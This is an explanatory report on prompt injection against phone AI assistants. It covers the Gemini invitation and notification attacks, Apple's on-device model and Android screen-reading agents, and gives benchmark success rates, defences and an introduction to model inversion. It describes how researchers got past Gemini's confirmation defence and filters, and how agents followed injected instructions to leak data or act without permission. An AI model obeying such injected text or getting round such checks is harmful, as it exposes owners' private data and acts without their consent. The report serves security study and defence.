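A likelihood score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". The impact score is the worst of the scores for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. A matrix then combines the likelihood and impact scores into a risk level.

The 73% figure depends much more on how the researchers scored impact than on the exact likelihood score. If one likelihood factor dropped by a point, the average would fall to 2.33 and the likelihood rating to "likely", but the same attacks would still rate as high or worse. The impact scheme treats even a negligible effect on the user's home as moderate harm to safety, and moderate harm that is likely counts as high risk. Switching on someone's lights therefore gets the same rating as finding out where they are.

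The text lists four critical risks, two very high and four high, which makes 10 of 14, or 71%, not 73%. The higher figure may come from counting 11 of 15, since the researchers' table lists two routes to the Zoom attack.

More importantly, "very likely" in this method means easy to carry out. The researchers did not report how often each attack worked when repeated, so their results cannot be compared with RSAC's 76%. They also did not estimate how many people attempt such attacks. The 73% is best read as a judgement about how much harm would result if a moderately skilled person tried, and the recorded demonstrations are good evidence for that judgement.

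### What Google changed

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. In a June statement, Google said it had added confirmations for risky actions, improved its detection of suspicious links, and deployed classifiers to detect injected instructions. It said it had also rerun the researchers' prompts along with many variations. Google described the techniques as "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live product.

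Nassi, Cohen and Yair predicted that a good set of defences would reduce every risk to medium or lower. They assumed that an attacker would then need a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. They did not test this, and Google's defences only partly matched the set they had in mind. Still, the assumption soon looked optimistic, because on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement, Yair reported a way around the new defences.

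### Notifications read aloud

SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, published the follow-up, *Gemini's Secret Affair*, on 3 June 2026. It describes an attack on Gemini's voice assistant for Android, which is again a cloud model reached through the phone. The injected text arrived in a notification, so anyone who could make the phone display one could attempt the attack, through WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, an ordinary text message or several other services. The attacker did not need an app on the phone.

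The simplest version changed only what Gemini said. When the owner asked for new notifications, Gemini announced a fake message from the owner's manager. Yair could also make Gemini attribute the false message to a real contact without knowing any of the contacts' names, so an attacker could send the same text to many people. These attacks needed no tools and only one request from the owner. The deception is harder to catch by ear because people often listen to notifications while driving, when they cannot check the screen.

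Making Gemini act was harder because Google's new defence blocked the old postponed-action technique in every attempt. From further trials, Yair inferred that the defence compared the owner's latest reply with Gemini's latest output and accepted a "yes" only if Gemini had just asked about that action. Yair then found ways to make an innocent "yes" look like consent to a question the owner did not know they had been asked.

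With that obstacle gone, Yair could again control windows, lights and a boiler, open web pages, and start a Zoom call that streamed the victim's video. The Zoom demonstration used a local server instead of a real website, so it tested the assistant's behaviour but not a complete attack over the internet.

Unlike the 2025 attacks, the follow-up also made lasting changes to the assistant. Gemini saved a false name for the user in its long-term memory, and in another test it scheduled a daily task to read out the user's recent messages. The memory belongs to the user's Google account, so a notification on the phone could affect Gemini on a tablet or smart speaker. SafeBreach did not show the scheduled task sending any messages to an attacker.

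The notification attack exposed somewhat less personal data than the invitations had. It produced live video and could reveal an approximate location through an opened web page, but SafeBreach lists no theft of emails or calendar entries. One of Google's changes may explain the difference. Yair found that Gemini seemed to refuse web addresses with extra data attached, which is how meeting titles had left the phone in 2025. If so, the 2025 fixes blocked one route for stealing data but did not stop the injections.

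Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reported that Google made the change on its servers, so phone owners had nothing to install. According to The Hacker News (2026), SafeBreach lists no CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) for the flaw. A server-side fix reaches everyone quickly, but outsiders have no version number to check and can't easily tell whether a later change has weakened the protection. The fix may not be final, since Yair had already beaten one generation of Google's defences.

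### Injections outside the laboratory

RSAC saw no sign that anyone had used its attack against real users, and TechRepublic reported the same of the notification flaw. These reports are some evidence that the attacks weren't used, but security researchers see very little of what happens on other people's phones. Victims may not notice an attack either, as in the courier example.

The evidence about the public web is better. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 copy of the web made by Common Crawl, a public archive. This half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles that only discussed it. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, on 9,676 pages belonging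 to 285 hosts. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387.

Injections are numerous but rare as a share of the web, appearing on about one page in 124,000. Across the full collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases, so most injections are copies of a few well-known formulas.

Most of the people who placed these injections do not appear to be trying to steal data. In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 81% of the injections on their own sites. Another 18% were in third-party posts such as job advertisements, and under 2% were in user contributions such as comments. About 4,000 of the injections in the full collection were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, some 3,000 to reveal whether a visitor was an AI, and about 1,500 to improve or damage someone's reputation. The most common template is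 meant to make a model return random numbers, which would disrupt a program copying the site but would not reveal anything about a phone's owner.

Many of these injections might never reach a phone assistant. Nearly half of those in the Common Crawl data were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. An assistant that loads only the page's text would not receive them.

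Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work, in 5,200 trials with 13 models asked to summarise web pages. At most 8% succeeded, on smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the models received the page with its structure preserved, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Phones run small models, so the 8% figure is more relevant to on-device summaries, though these trials did not use a phone assistant. Much of the gap between 8% and RSAC's 76% is probably because RSAC used computer-optimised text, while most site owners had pasted in a familiar phrase.

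The survey shows that people plant instructions for AI systems outside laboratories, but it is a limited measure of the danger to phones. It searched for known phrases, so it would miss injections written in an original way and the gibberish of Neural Exec. It also covered only public pages, while the Gemini attacks arrived in invitations, emails and notifications, which no public archive contains. We still don't know whether anyone has used a planted instruction to steal data from a phone, and the companies that run the assistants are in the best position to find out.

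### The new Siri

Siri AI can search personal data and act in apps, so it would be a more rewarding target than the model that RSAC attacked. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published demonstration of prompt injection against it on iOS 27. This is weak evidence that it is secure, because Apple had released it less than twelve weeks earlier, and a serious flaw found on the first day could easily still be confidential. RSAC's attack became public about six months after the researchers reported it to Apple, and SafeBreach's became public more than nine months after Yair reported it to Google.

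Apple's lists of security fixes are not much help either. In *Here's every security fix included in iOS 27 and iPadOS 27*, Mendes (2026) counted more than 120 entries, some for flaws that could expose sensitive user data. But the list for iOS 26.4 omitted the change that RSAC described, so Apple may repair an injection flaw without listing it.

In October, iOS 27.2 added a setting that lets owners exclude chosen apps from Siri AI, according to *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* (Klosowski, 2026). Klosowski writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had campaigned for the setting. Excluding a messaging app should keep its contents away from the assistant. This might also block instructions that strangers send in messages, but nobody seems to have tested the setting against an attack.

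### The demonstrated attacks compared

| System | Where the model ran | Data reached in the tests | What the user had to do | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model, called by apps (RSAC) | On the device | None; the model output a chosen sentence | Use an app that processes the attacker's text | Hardening in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, March 2026; Apple has not described it |
| Gemini, through invitations and emails (*Invitation Is All You Need!*) | Google's cloud | Six meeting titles, an email subject, approximate location, live video | Ask about events or emails, then reply | Confirmations, link checks and classifiers, in place by June 2025 |
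| Gemini's voice assistant, through notifications (SafeBreach) | Google's cloud | Live video; approximate location through an opened web page | Ask for notifications; for actions, also answer a question | Improved classifier on Google's servers, confirmed November 2025 |

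## Test results for AI agents that operate phone apps

Gemini acts through tools that Google built for it, such as its calendar agent. Other agents need no special tools because they operate apps as a person would, by looking at the screen and tapping. Researchers can run these agents on their own equipment and repeat an attack many times, so their studies report success rates, unlike the Gemini demonstrations.

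### How an agent reads a screen and acts on it

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Assistants to Adversaries*, reverse-engineered nine Android agents, four of them commercial, and described a common loop in which the agent examines the screen, chooses an action, carries it out, and examines the screen again to see what changed. For example, to send a WeChat message about a meeting, the agent opens the app, finds the right chat, types the text and taps send.

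An agent can examine the screen by taking a screenshot, in which text-recognition software or an image-reading model picks out words and icons. It can also read the accessibility tree, which includes the position of each button and piece of text. Of ten systems listed in *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), six use screenshots alone and four use both.

An agent may tap and type through Android's accessibility service, debugging commands from a connected computer or, if the phone's maker built the agent, the operating system's own input functions. Some agents choose screen coordinates to tap and do not check the screen again before tapping. Wu and colleagues tested nine agents with a malicious app that showed a pop-up just before the tap landed, and none withstood the attack.

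Android normally stops one app from reading another's data. An agent that reads the screen bypasses this separation, because text from whichever app is open enters the same context as the owner's request. The model may treat a stranger's message, a product description or a contact's notes as a command, and the agent can then open a different app and act there.

Personal data can also leave the phone without an attack, because these agents often send screenshots to cloud models. In tests with invented users, Cen and colleagues found that such models could extract up to 82.5% of the personal details in the screenshots. This potential exposure to the cloud operator (class A5) is a separate problem from injection.

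### Three sets of tests

*MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2024), an early set of tests, included 50 injection tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the injection in 15 of them, the best result among the three cloud models reported. Three studies from 2026 went into more detail.

Deivasigamani and colleagues ran 420 trials on real Samsung phones, using the nine injection routes of *Not an A11y*. They tested the MobileRun and Mobile-Use frameworks with two open models, Gemma 4 (31 billion weights) and Qwen3.6 (35 billion). The attacker could control content such as a notification or web page, but not the owner's request, the model or the agent's code. The ninth route required more access because the attacker had to alter a guide that MobileRun stores for operating an app. The researchers ran every combination five times and scored the logs by hand.

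*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 142 tasks involving 13 apps on emulated Android phones. The user's request is always harmless, and the attacker's text is in a message, web page, social media post, stored record or tool result that the agent should encounter during the task. The attacker can supply content through ordinary channels but cannot tamper with the agent itself. A program checks the phone's final state, for instance whether an email went to the attacker's address. If it finds neither the harm nor a completed task, a language model judges the log. A human expert agreed with the model in 70 of 76 cases.

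In *MobileInject*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined nine everyday tasks with 12 attacker goals to make 108 test cases, which also ran on an emulated phone. They tested nine models in each of two frameworks, MobAgent and M3A. The attacker could put text in the screen image, in the written description of the interface, or in both. Programs checked whether the agent had completed the user's task or the attacker's goal, and an automated evaluator looked for signs of the attack in the agent's reasoning and actions.

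### One trial, four scores

Suppose the owner asks an agent to open an app and summarise what it shows. The app's accessibility tree contains a hidden instruction to find the phone's build number in the settings and report it. The agent adds this to its plan and opens the settings, but cannot find the number. It then returns to the app and writes a correct summary.

| Score | What it measures | This trial |
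|---|---|---|
| Task completion | The agent did what the owner asked | Yes |
| Drift from the task | The agent adopted the injected instruction in its reasoning, memory or plan | Yes |
| Unauthorised action | The agent took at least one step towards the attacker's goal | Yes |
| Full success | The agent achieved the attacker's goal | No |

Deivasigamani and colleagues report the last three scores. They do not count an agent as having drifted if it only mentions the injected text in its summary. The scores can differ widely. When Gemma used screenshots and a separate planning step, an instruction in a calendar entry caused drift and an unauthorised action in all five trials, but the attack fully succeeded in only two.

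Chen and colleagues instead sort each run into one of five outcomes: the agent fully carried out the attack, partly carried it out, resisted it and finished the task, resisted it but did not finish, or never reached the attacker's text. Their attack success rate includes partial attacks and leaves out runs that never reached the text. For Gemini 3 Pro, with 76 full attacks, 11 partial ones and 12 runs that never got there, it is:

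(76 + 11) / (142 − 12) = 66.9%

Leaving out those 12 runs is sensible because, as *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out, a test with the attack at one fixed place can count an agent as safe merely because it took a different route. However, the scoring by Chen and colleagues seems to have another gap, because only runs with an unfinished task go to the judge. The build-number trial would probably count as resisted, even though the agent had opened the settings for the attacker.

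### How often the attacks succeeded

Every agent in *MobileWorldSafety* was vulnerable. The percentages in this table exclude runs that never reached the attacker's text.

| Model | Attack fully or partly carried out | Attack resisted and task finished | Runs that never reached the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.9% | 30.0% | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion weights) | 51.6% | 46.8% | 18 |
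| Kimi K2.5 | 49.2% | 43.2% | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 44.2% | 22 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 (32 billion) | 44.3% | 50.9% | 36 |
| MAI-UI (8 billion) | 40.4% | 47.2% | 53 |

In *Not an A11y*, attack success depended on the framework as well as the model. On the eight routes tested on both frameworks, attacks on MobileRun fully succeeded in 80% of trials with Gemma and 49% with Qwen, compared with 75% and 15% on Mobile-Use. The paper's own averages for MobileRun are slightly higher, at 82% and 54%, because they include the ninth route, where attacks never failed.

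Attacks succeeded more often when the injected text looked like part of the task. On MobileRun, an attack that listed the build number as an item on a shopping list succeeded in 90% of trials with either Gemma or Qwen. Text that Chrome displayed over the screen while the agent was working in Telegram succeeded in 50% of trials with Gemma and 5% with Qwen. Chen and colleagues likewise found that messages addressed to the user were effective against all the general-purpose models, while injections in tool results were the least effective against every agent.

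*MobileInject* produced similar overall rates. Agents achieved the attacker's goal in about half of the cases in each framework, and completed the user's task in only 18% with MobAgent and 11% with M3A. To compare text and image attacks, Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on four of the everyday tasks. The attack succeeded 28% of the time when the instruction appeared twice in the screen image, 73% when it appeared twice in the interface description, and 85% when it appeared once in each. An ordinary text message would normally appear in both sources, so it could deliver the combined attack to an agent that reads both.

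### Whether larger models or more reasoning help

Attacks succeeded more often against Google's larger model than its smaller one. Chen and colleagues recorded successful attacks in 66.9% of runs with Gemini 3 Pro, 57.9% with Gemini 3 Flash when it reasoned before acting, and 51.2% with Flash when it did not. They explain that attackers can exploit a model's stronger ability to operate apps. They attribute part of the difference to runs that ended before the agent reached the attacker's text. There were 12 of these with Pro, 16 with Flash when it reasoned, and 21 when it did not.

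The success rate already excludes those early failures, so they cannot explain much of Pro's higher rate. Even if all nine extra failures of the non-reasoning Flash had been successful attacks, its rate would have risen only to about 55%. Pro followed the attacker's text more often after reaching it, and the researchers did not establish why. They ran each task only once per model, so chance could also account for some of the nine-point gap between Pro and the reasoning version of Flash.

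Chen and colleagues also found that Qwen3.5 completed 89 of the 142 tasks without any attack, and that most of the runs attackers derailed were on tasks it would have failed anyway. They suggest that a clear injected instruction gives a struggling agent an easy next step. Greater ability might therefore protect an agent in some situations and expose it in others.

The other comparisons don't show a consistent effect of size. Gemma and Qwen3.6 are nearly the same size, yet attacks on Mobile-Use succeeded five times as often with Gemma. In *MobileInject*, the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did worse than the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, but the smaller model is also newer. Newer models were not reliably safe either. With Gemini 3 Flash, attacks still succeeded in 24% of cases on MobAgent and 55% on M3A, compared with 78% and 70% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

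An attack can also have a low success rate because the model is not capable enough to carry it out. With M3A, the model GLM-4.6V adopted the attacker's goal in its reasoning in 78% of cases but achieved it in only 15%, and it completed none of the user's tasks. A more capable model with the same weakness could do much more damage.

Reasoning before acting did not protect Gemini 3 Flash. Full attacks barely changed (58 without reasoning, 57 with it), but partial attacks rose from 4 to 16. Runs that resisted the attack without finishing the task fell from 12 to 5. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have tried to reconcile the suspicious instruction with the user's request instead of giving up, though giving up would have been better for privacy.

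Deivasigamani and colleagues compared MobileRun's direct mode with a mode that adds a separate planning step. Their averages for the planning mode include the ninth route, which the direct mode never faced. On the eight shared routes, planning changed the success rate as follows:

| Model and input | Direct mode | With planning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, accessibility tree only | 85% | 88% |
| Gemma, with screenshots | 90% | 58% |
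| Qwen, accessibility tree only | 55% | 53% |
| Qwen, with screenshots | 43% | 45% |

Planning made a clear difference only for Gemma with screenshots. Each figure comes from 40 trials, so differences of two or three points mean little. Screenshots did not reliably expose hidden text. When an instruction was visible only in the accessibility tree, Gemma with planning and screenshots still carried it out in all five trials.

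### Adding a safety instruction

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to trust what it reads in apps. When Chen and colleagues added this instruction for two models, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 51.6% to 37.0% for Qwen3.5 and from 57.9% to 41.5% for the reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash.

In many of the runs where this protection prevented an attack, the agent seems to have left the user's task unfinished. The number of runs in which the agent resisted the attack but did not do what the user had asked rose from 2 to 20 for Qwen and from 5 to 19 for Gemini. The number of tasks finished safely rose only slightly, from 58 to 60 for Qwen and from 48 to 53 for Gemini. An unfinished task is much better than a leaked password, but owners may switch off a protection that often stops the assistant from working. Adding a scanner for injected text and a check before each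 action reduced Qwen's rate only a little further, to 35.7%.

Wang and colleagues tried five kinds of safety prompt on GLM-4.5V, one of the most vulnerable models in their tests. The best reduced the attack success rate from 83% to 70%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Marking off untrusted content with delimiters made no useful difference (84%). A safety prompt is worth including, but it is unsafe to rely on it alone.

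### What the results mean for personal data

These rates come from staged tests, so they don't measure a phone owner's chance of losing data. The researchers set up the apps, messages and records, and placed attacks on the agent's path. Chen and colleagues also simplified some tasks so that agents would reach the attacker's text more often. A real owner might rarely encounter an injection, and a commercial assistant might ask for confirmation before sending anything.

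The models also did not run on phone hardware. Four of the six models in the main *MobileWorldSafety* comparison were cloud services, and the other two ran on the researchers' graphics processors. *Not an A11y* used real phones, but the agents called their models through a separate connection. The studies therefore measure how agents behave when operating a phone and give only indirect evidence about on-device models.

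Few of the attacks aimed to steal personal data. *Not an A11y* mostly used the build number as a stand-in for such data, and only 18 of the 108 cases in *MobileInject* concerned privacy leaks. The share was larger in *MobileProbe*, where 27 of the 83 attacks targeted confidential information.

Attacks that targeted private data often worked. In *MobileInject*, attacks designed to leak private data succeeded in 70% of cases on average with the MobAgent framework, the highest rate of any category. They succeeded in half of cases against Gemini 3 Flash, the most resistant model in that framework. In *MobileWorldSafety*, most agents were consistently vulnerable to attacks seeking passwords, private documents or confidential messages. Attacks seeking locations, home addresses or travel plans generally succeeded less often, except against Gemini 3 Pro.

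The ninth route in *Not an A11y* also involved more sensitive information. The owner asked the agent to read the latest email, and the altered guide directed it to take an unauthorised action, such as forwarding what it had read. The attack succeeded in all 20 trials. However, an attacker with the access this requires (usually class A6) might be able to take the data without using the agent.

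## Defences against prompt injection on phones

Most of the agents in those tests relied on the model itself to resist injections. Commercial assistants add other defences, some of which act before the model reads anything and some after it proposes an action.

### Keeping apps out of the assistant's reach

Blocking an assistant's access to an app stops it from reading the app's messages, so it can't leak them or follow instructions inside them, even if nobody recognises the attack. However, the phone's owner can no longer use the assistant with that app, and the block fails if the app's content reaches the assistant by another route.

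Siri AI merged Siri with Spotlight, so pulling down on an iPhone's screen to look for a contact now also invokes Siri. Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, told owners in September that they still had some control over what Siri accesses. *Siri's Access To Your Personal Data Is Greater Than Ever* (Adorno, 2026) describes one such control, a "Learn from this App" switch for each app under App Access in Siri's settings.

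When iOS 27.2 added the option to exclude apps, Klosowski wrote that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had found the launch settings "pretty confusing". The EFF worried most that messages from secure apps might go to the cloud without the owner knowing. Apple still offers no way to keep all of its AI features on the phone, as a product manager confirmed in *Apple Intelligence Management*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum.

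As of 29 November, Android owners could turn off Gemini's automatic screen reading only for all apps at once, and the setting did not affect questions they asked about the screen themselves, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026). Separate permissions control whether Gemini can operate apps. Google states in *Android's Agentic Future* that Gemini can work only in apps the owner allows, and promises a setting for individual apps later in the year.

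Developers can also protect their own apps. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Whittaker (2026) announced on 20 November that the encrypted messaging app Signal was restricting what phone assistants can capture from its chats. On iOS 27, Signal blocks screenshots by default. On Android, it blocks them only after detecting an assistant that is trying to read the screen, because on many manufacturers' phones Signal cannot tell when a screenshot has failed, and owners would not know why. On both systems, the protection also blocks the owner's own screenshots unless they turn it off.

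Whittaker calls the remedy incomplete. An assistant might read Signal's data from the phone's files instead of the screen, and Signal has found no reliable way to block screenshots on the Mac. If the setting is off on even one device in a chat, everyone's messages there can be exposed.

Notifications are probably the most important gap in defences against prompt injection. SafeBreach listed Signal among the apps whose notifications could carry an injection to Gemini, and blocking screenshots inside Signal doesn't hide notification previews that appear outside the app. Whittaker wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to let developers opt their apps out of all AI access, including access to notifications.

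### Labels on untrusted content

Software can mark a message as untrusted once it is in the model's context. The Android Developers site advises app makers to enclose outside text between markers, neutralise any copies of those markers inside the text, and tell the model to ignore commands in the text. Gemini similarly surrounds content with reminders to stick to the user's task.

Labels are easy to add and may stop crude injections, but their effect depends on how strongly they influence the model's output. In the tests on phone agents, such markers and warnings helped modestly at best.

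### Training the model to resist

Developers can also train a model on examples of injections so that it learns to ignore them. Google did this for Gemini 2.5 and tested the model against an attack much like the courier email. A simulated user mentioned a passport number in a conversation and later asked Gemini to summarise a new email. The email contained an injection meant to make Gemini send the number to an attacker.

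Google used three automated methods to search for injections that worked, then tested the best ones on 500 conversations held out from the search. The table shows how often the attacker received the passport number. All five models run in Google's cloud.

| Search method | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More persuasive wording | 96.2% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 98.2% | 61.4% |
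| Added random text | 84.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| Invented scenarios | 82.2% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 87.8% | 30.8% |

An attacker can use whichever method works best, so the highest success rate in each column matters most. Between Gemini 1.5 and 2.5, that rate fell from 96.2% to 53.6% for Flash and from 99.4% to 63.8% for Pro. These results support Google DeepMind's (2025) description of Gemini 2.5 as its most secure model family, but the best attack still succeeded more than half the time. Testing only one kind of attack can be misleading, since 2.5 Flash would look almost immune if judged by the 4.2% row alone.

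Two of the methods had access to the model's own probability of obeying the injection, which outsiders usually cannot see. The third used only the model's replies. The tests also measured the model without the filters and confirmations used in Google's products, so they do not give the success rate against a Gemini user.

Google does not seem to have published newer figures of this kind. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, reports that training has made attacks succeed less often without harming Gemini's routine work, but gives no numbers. Google must have some, because it tests each new defence by simulating attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps with the defence on and off. Outsiders have tested newer versions of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro in *MobileWorldSafety*, but on different tasks, so their results can't show whether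 the passport attack has become harder.

### Filters on input and output

A filter checks content before the model reads it or after the model has answered. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files. Gemini leaves out retrieved items that contain such instructions, and withholds the answer if every item does. A false alarm could therefore remove a genuine email from a summary.

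When it displays a response, Gemini does not load images from outside addresses. This blocks the route EchoLeak used, no matter what an attacker tricks the model into writing. Gemini also removes links that Google's systems judge suspicious, but those systems can misjudge a harmful link as safe.

Android Developers' *Prevent sensitive information disclosure* suggests that apps search a model's output for patterns such as card numbers and email addresses, then block or redact what they find. Such a search would probably miss the alarm code in the courier example, which may be only four digits.

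RSAC got past Apple's filters by disguising the forbidden words, and Yair beat a generation of Google's defences by trial and error. Larger studies suggest that attackers usually succeed when they adapt to a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules). They defeated all twelve, most with success rates above 90%. Of the four filters they tested, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

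The attacks on the filters used the filters' confidence scores as feedback. Someone emailing a stranger's phone would not normally see those scores, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to attacks on phones. The general finding is harder to dismiss, partly because Nasr and colleagues include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, companies that need such defences to work.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues found much the same for agents. They bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50%. Adapting an attack is also getting easier. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, AI coding assistants read the code of three recent defences and devised attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. None of these three studies tested a phone assistant.

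### Limits on tool calls

If an injection gets through, the damage depends on which tools the model can call. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends tools that each do one specific thing, and software that checks every call instead of trusting the model. For example, an app could give the model a tool that finds one contact by name instead of giving it the full contact list.

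An assistant can also limit its tools for each request, for example by switching off message search and links while it summarises an email. This would stop the courier attack. But someone has to work out in advance which tools each kind of request needs, and an assistant with too few will fail at legitimate tasks.

Harmless-looking tools can also be dangerous in combination. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that can only find and move files. An injection could make it find a sensitive file and move it to a public network drive. Google has rules about which tools Gemini may use in sequence, and Gavish notes that the company can change such rules faster than it can retrain a model.

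### Confirmation by the owner

The assistant can ask the owner to approve an action before it takes effect. Android Developers tells app makers to require approval before a model sends a message, makes a purchase or changes a setting. Gemini asks for confirmation before some risky actions, such as deleting calendar events.

An assistant that asked for confirmation before every action would save its owner little work, so designers have to decide which actions need it. AppleInsider describes how Apple researchers classify actions by whether they can be undone, affect other people, cost money or change privacy settings. Opening a web page sent the alarm code off the phone, even though that action looks harmless by most of these criteria.

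Confirmation also depends on the owner noticing that something is wrong. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that reviewing a draft by voice is much harder than on a screen. Even a careful reader can miss private data that an injection has hidden in a draft as invisible characters. Yair's attack required no persuasion, because the owner did not know what their "yes" would approve.

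### A design that does not rely on the model's judgement

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that injections will sometimes fool the model. They argue that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. For example, the assistant can let untrusted text fill in data fields but never choose actions.

Suppose the owner's sister texts to ask when they will get in, and the owner tells the assistant, "Reply to this message with my arrival time." A strict version of the design, combining two of the paper's patterns, would work like this:

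1. A planning model reads the owner's request but not the sister's text. It writes a fixed plan: find the owner's next flight, extract the arrival time, and send it as a reply.
2. Ordinary software searches the owner's email and calendar for the flight.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the search results and returns an arrival time. Software rejects anything that is not a time.
4. Software puts the time into a set sentence, such as "I land at 18:05", and sends it to whoever wrote the selected message. It takes the recipient from the phone's record of the conversation, not from anything a model has read.

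The planning model never receives the arrival time. It uses a placeholder, which software replaces with the actual time at the end.

Suppose the search also returns an attacker's email with instructions to find the alarm code and send it to the attacker. The second model may try to follow them, but it has no tools and can return only a time. The plan has no step that searches for an alarm code or writes to the attacker. At worst, the assistant sends the sister the wrong time or doesn't reply.

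The restrictions on the time and the recipient matter as much as the fixed plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that with a fixed plan alone, an injection could still change an email's recipient or wording. If a model that had read the attacker's text also wrote the reply freely, the reply could include private information from the search results.

This security comes at the cost of some useful requests:

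| Request | Under the strict rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Reply with my arrival time" | Allowed | The owner has chosen both the information and the action |
| "Reply with whatever she's asking for" | Forbidden | Her message would choose which information to look up |
| "Do what the school's email asks" | Forbidden | The email would choose the actions |
| "If my flight is late, move dinner to nine" | Forbidden, unless the rule makes an exception for a yes-or-no value | The airline's data would decide whether the assistant acts |
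| "Deal with my inbox" | Forbidden | Each email would determine what happens next |

The exception for the dinner request would be fairly safe, because false flight data could only make the assistant move dinner unnecessarily.

The second request is harder to handle. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a nearly identical one and show that a looser version of the design can handle it, but the sender's message could then make the assistant look up extra private information and hide it in the reply. They expect the looser version to preserve most uses of an email and calendar assistant, because its choice of actions rarely needs to depend on what a message contains. That seems right for short requests but is less convincing for agents that operate apps by looking at the screen, since they choose each tap based on what the last one revealed.

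### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Google's case for its approach is that several imperfect layers make an attack harder and more expensive. Suppose, purely for illustration, that filters miss 10% of injections, the model obeys half of those, and the owner approves half of the resulting actions. The share of injections that succeed would be:

0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%

People already accept some risk from email. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and few people stop using email because of the rest. They might similarly accept the remaining risk of prompt injection in a phone assistant that asks before sending anything and whose maker fixes new weaknesses quickly.

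The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and an attacker who designs an injection to beat all three can make them fail together. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts on the same person would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts also give the vendor more chances to notice the attack and block it, so the speed of repairs matters.

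Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. Google does not promise a guarantee either, and Gavish writes that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". The disagreement is over how much an assistant should be allowed to do without a guarantee.

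The published evidence supports being fairly permissive with an assistant that only summarises text and cannot send data out, but not with one that can search all of a person's messages and contact the outside world without asking. For the second kind, vendors would need to publish how often attacks succeed against the complete product when the attackers know its defences, and neither Apple nor Google appears to have done so.

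## Recovering private text from embeddings and internal states

Prompt injection gets data out through the assistant's answers and tools. In model inversion, the attacker instead reconstructs private data from numbers that a model has computed from it, such as an embedding in a phone's search index.

### What model inversion originally meant

The term "model inversion" comes from *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), which examined a simple statistical model that predicts how much of the blood thinner warfarin a patient needs. The model's inputs include the patient's age, height, weight and variants of two genes. Medical researchers often publish such models while keeping the patients' records private. Fredrikson and colleagues tested whether someone who had the model, a patient's actual dose and some background facts could infer one of the genetic variants.

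The attacker runs the model with each possible variant and checks how close the predicted dose is to the real one, giving more weight to common variants. The attack identified the right variant up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% without the model.

The following year, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, used a model trained on survey answers to infer whether a respondent had admitted to infidelity. They also reconstructed faces from face-recognition models. Given only a person's name, the attack adjusted an image to maximize the model's confidence that it showed that person. For the most vulnerable of three models, people shown the reconstructed image picked the right person out of a line-up more than 80% of the time on average.

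These attacks mainly threatened people whose data was used to train the model. Researchers later used the same term for recovering the text that someone gives a language model, which for a phone assistant means the context. The newer attacks look very different from the warfarin study, but in most of them the attacker still guesses an input, runs a model on it and compares the results.

### From an embedding back to a message

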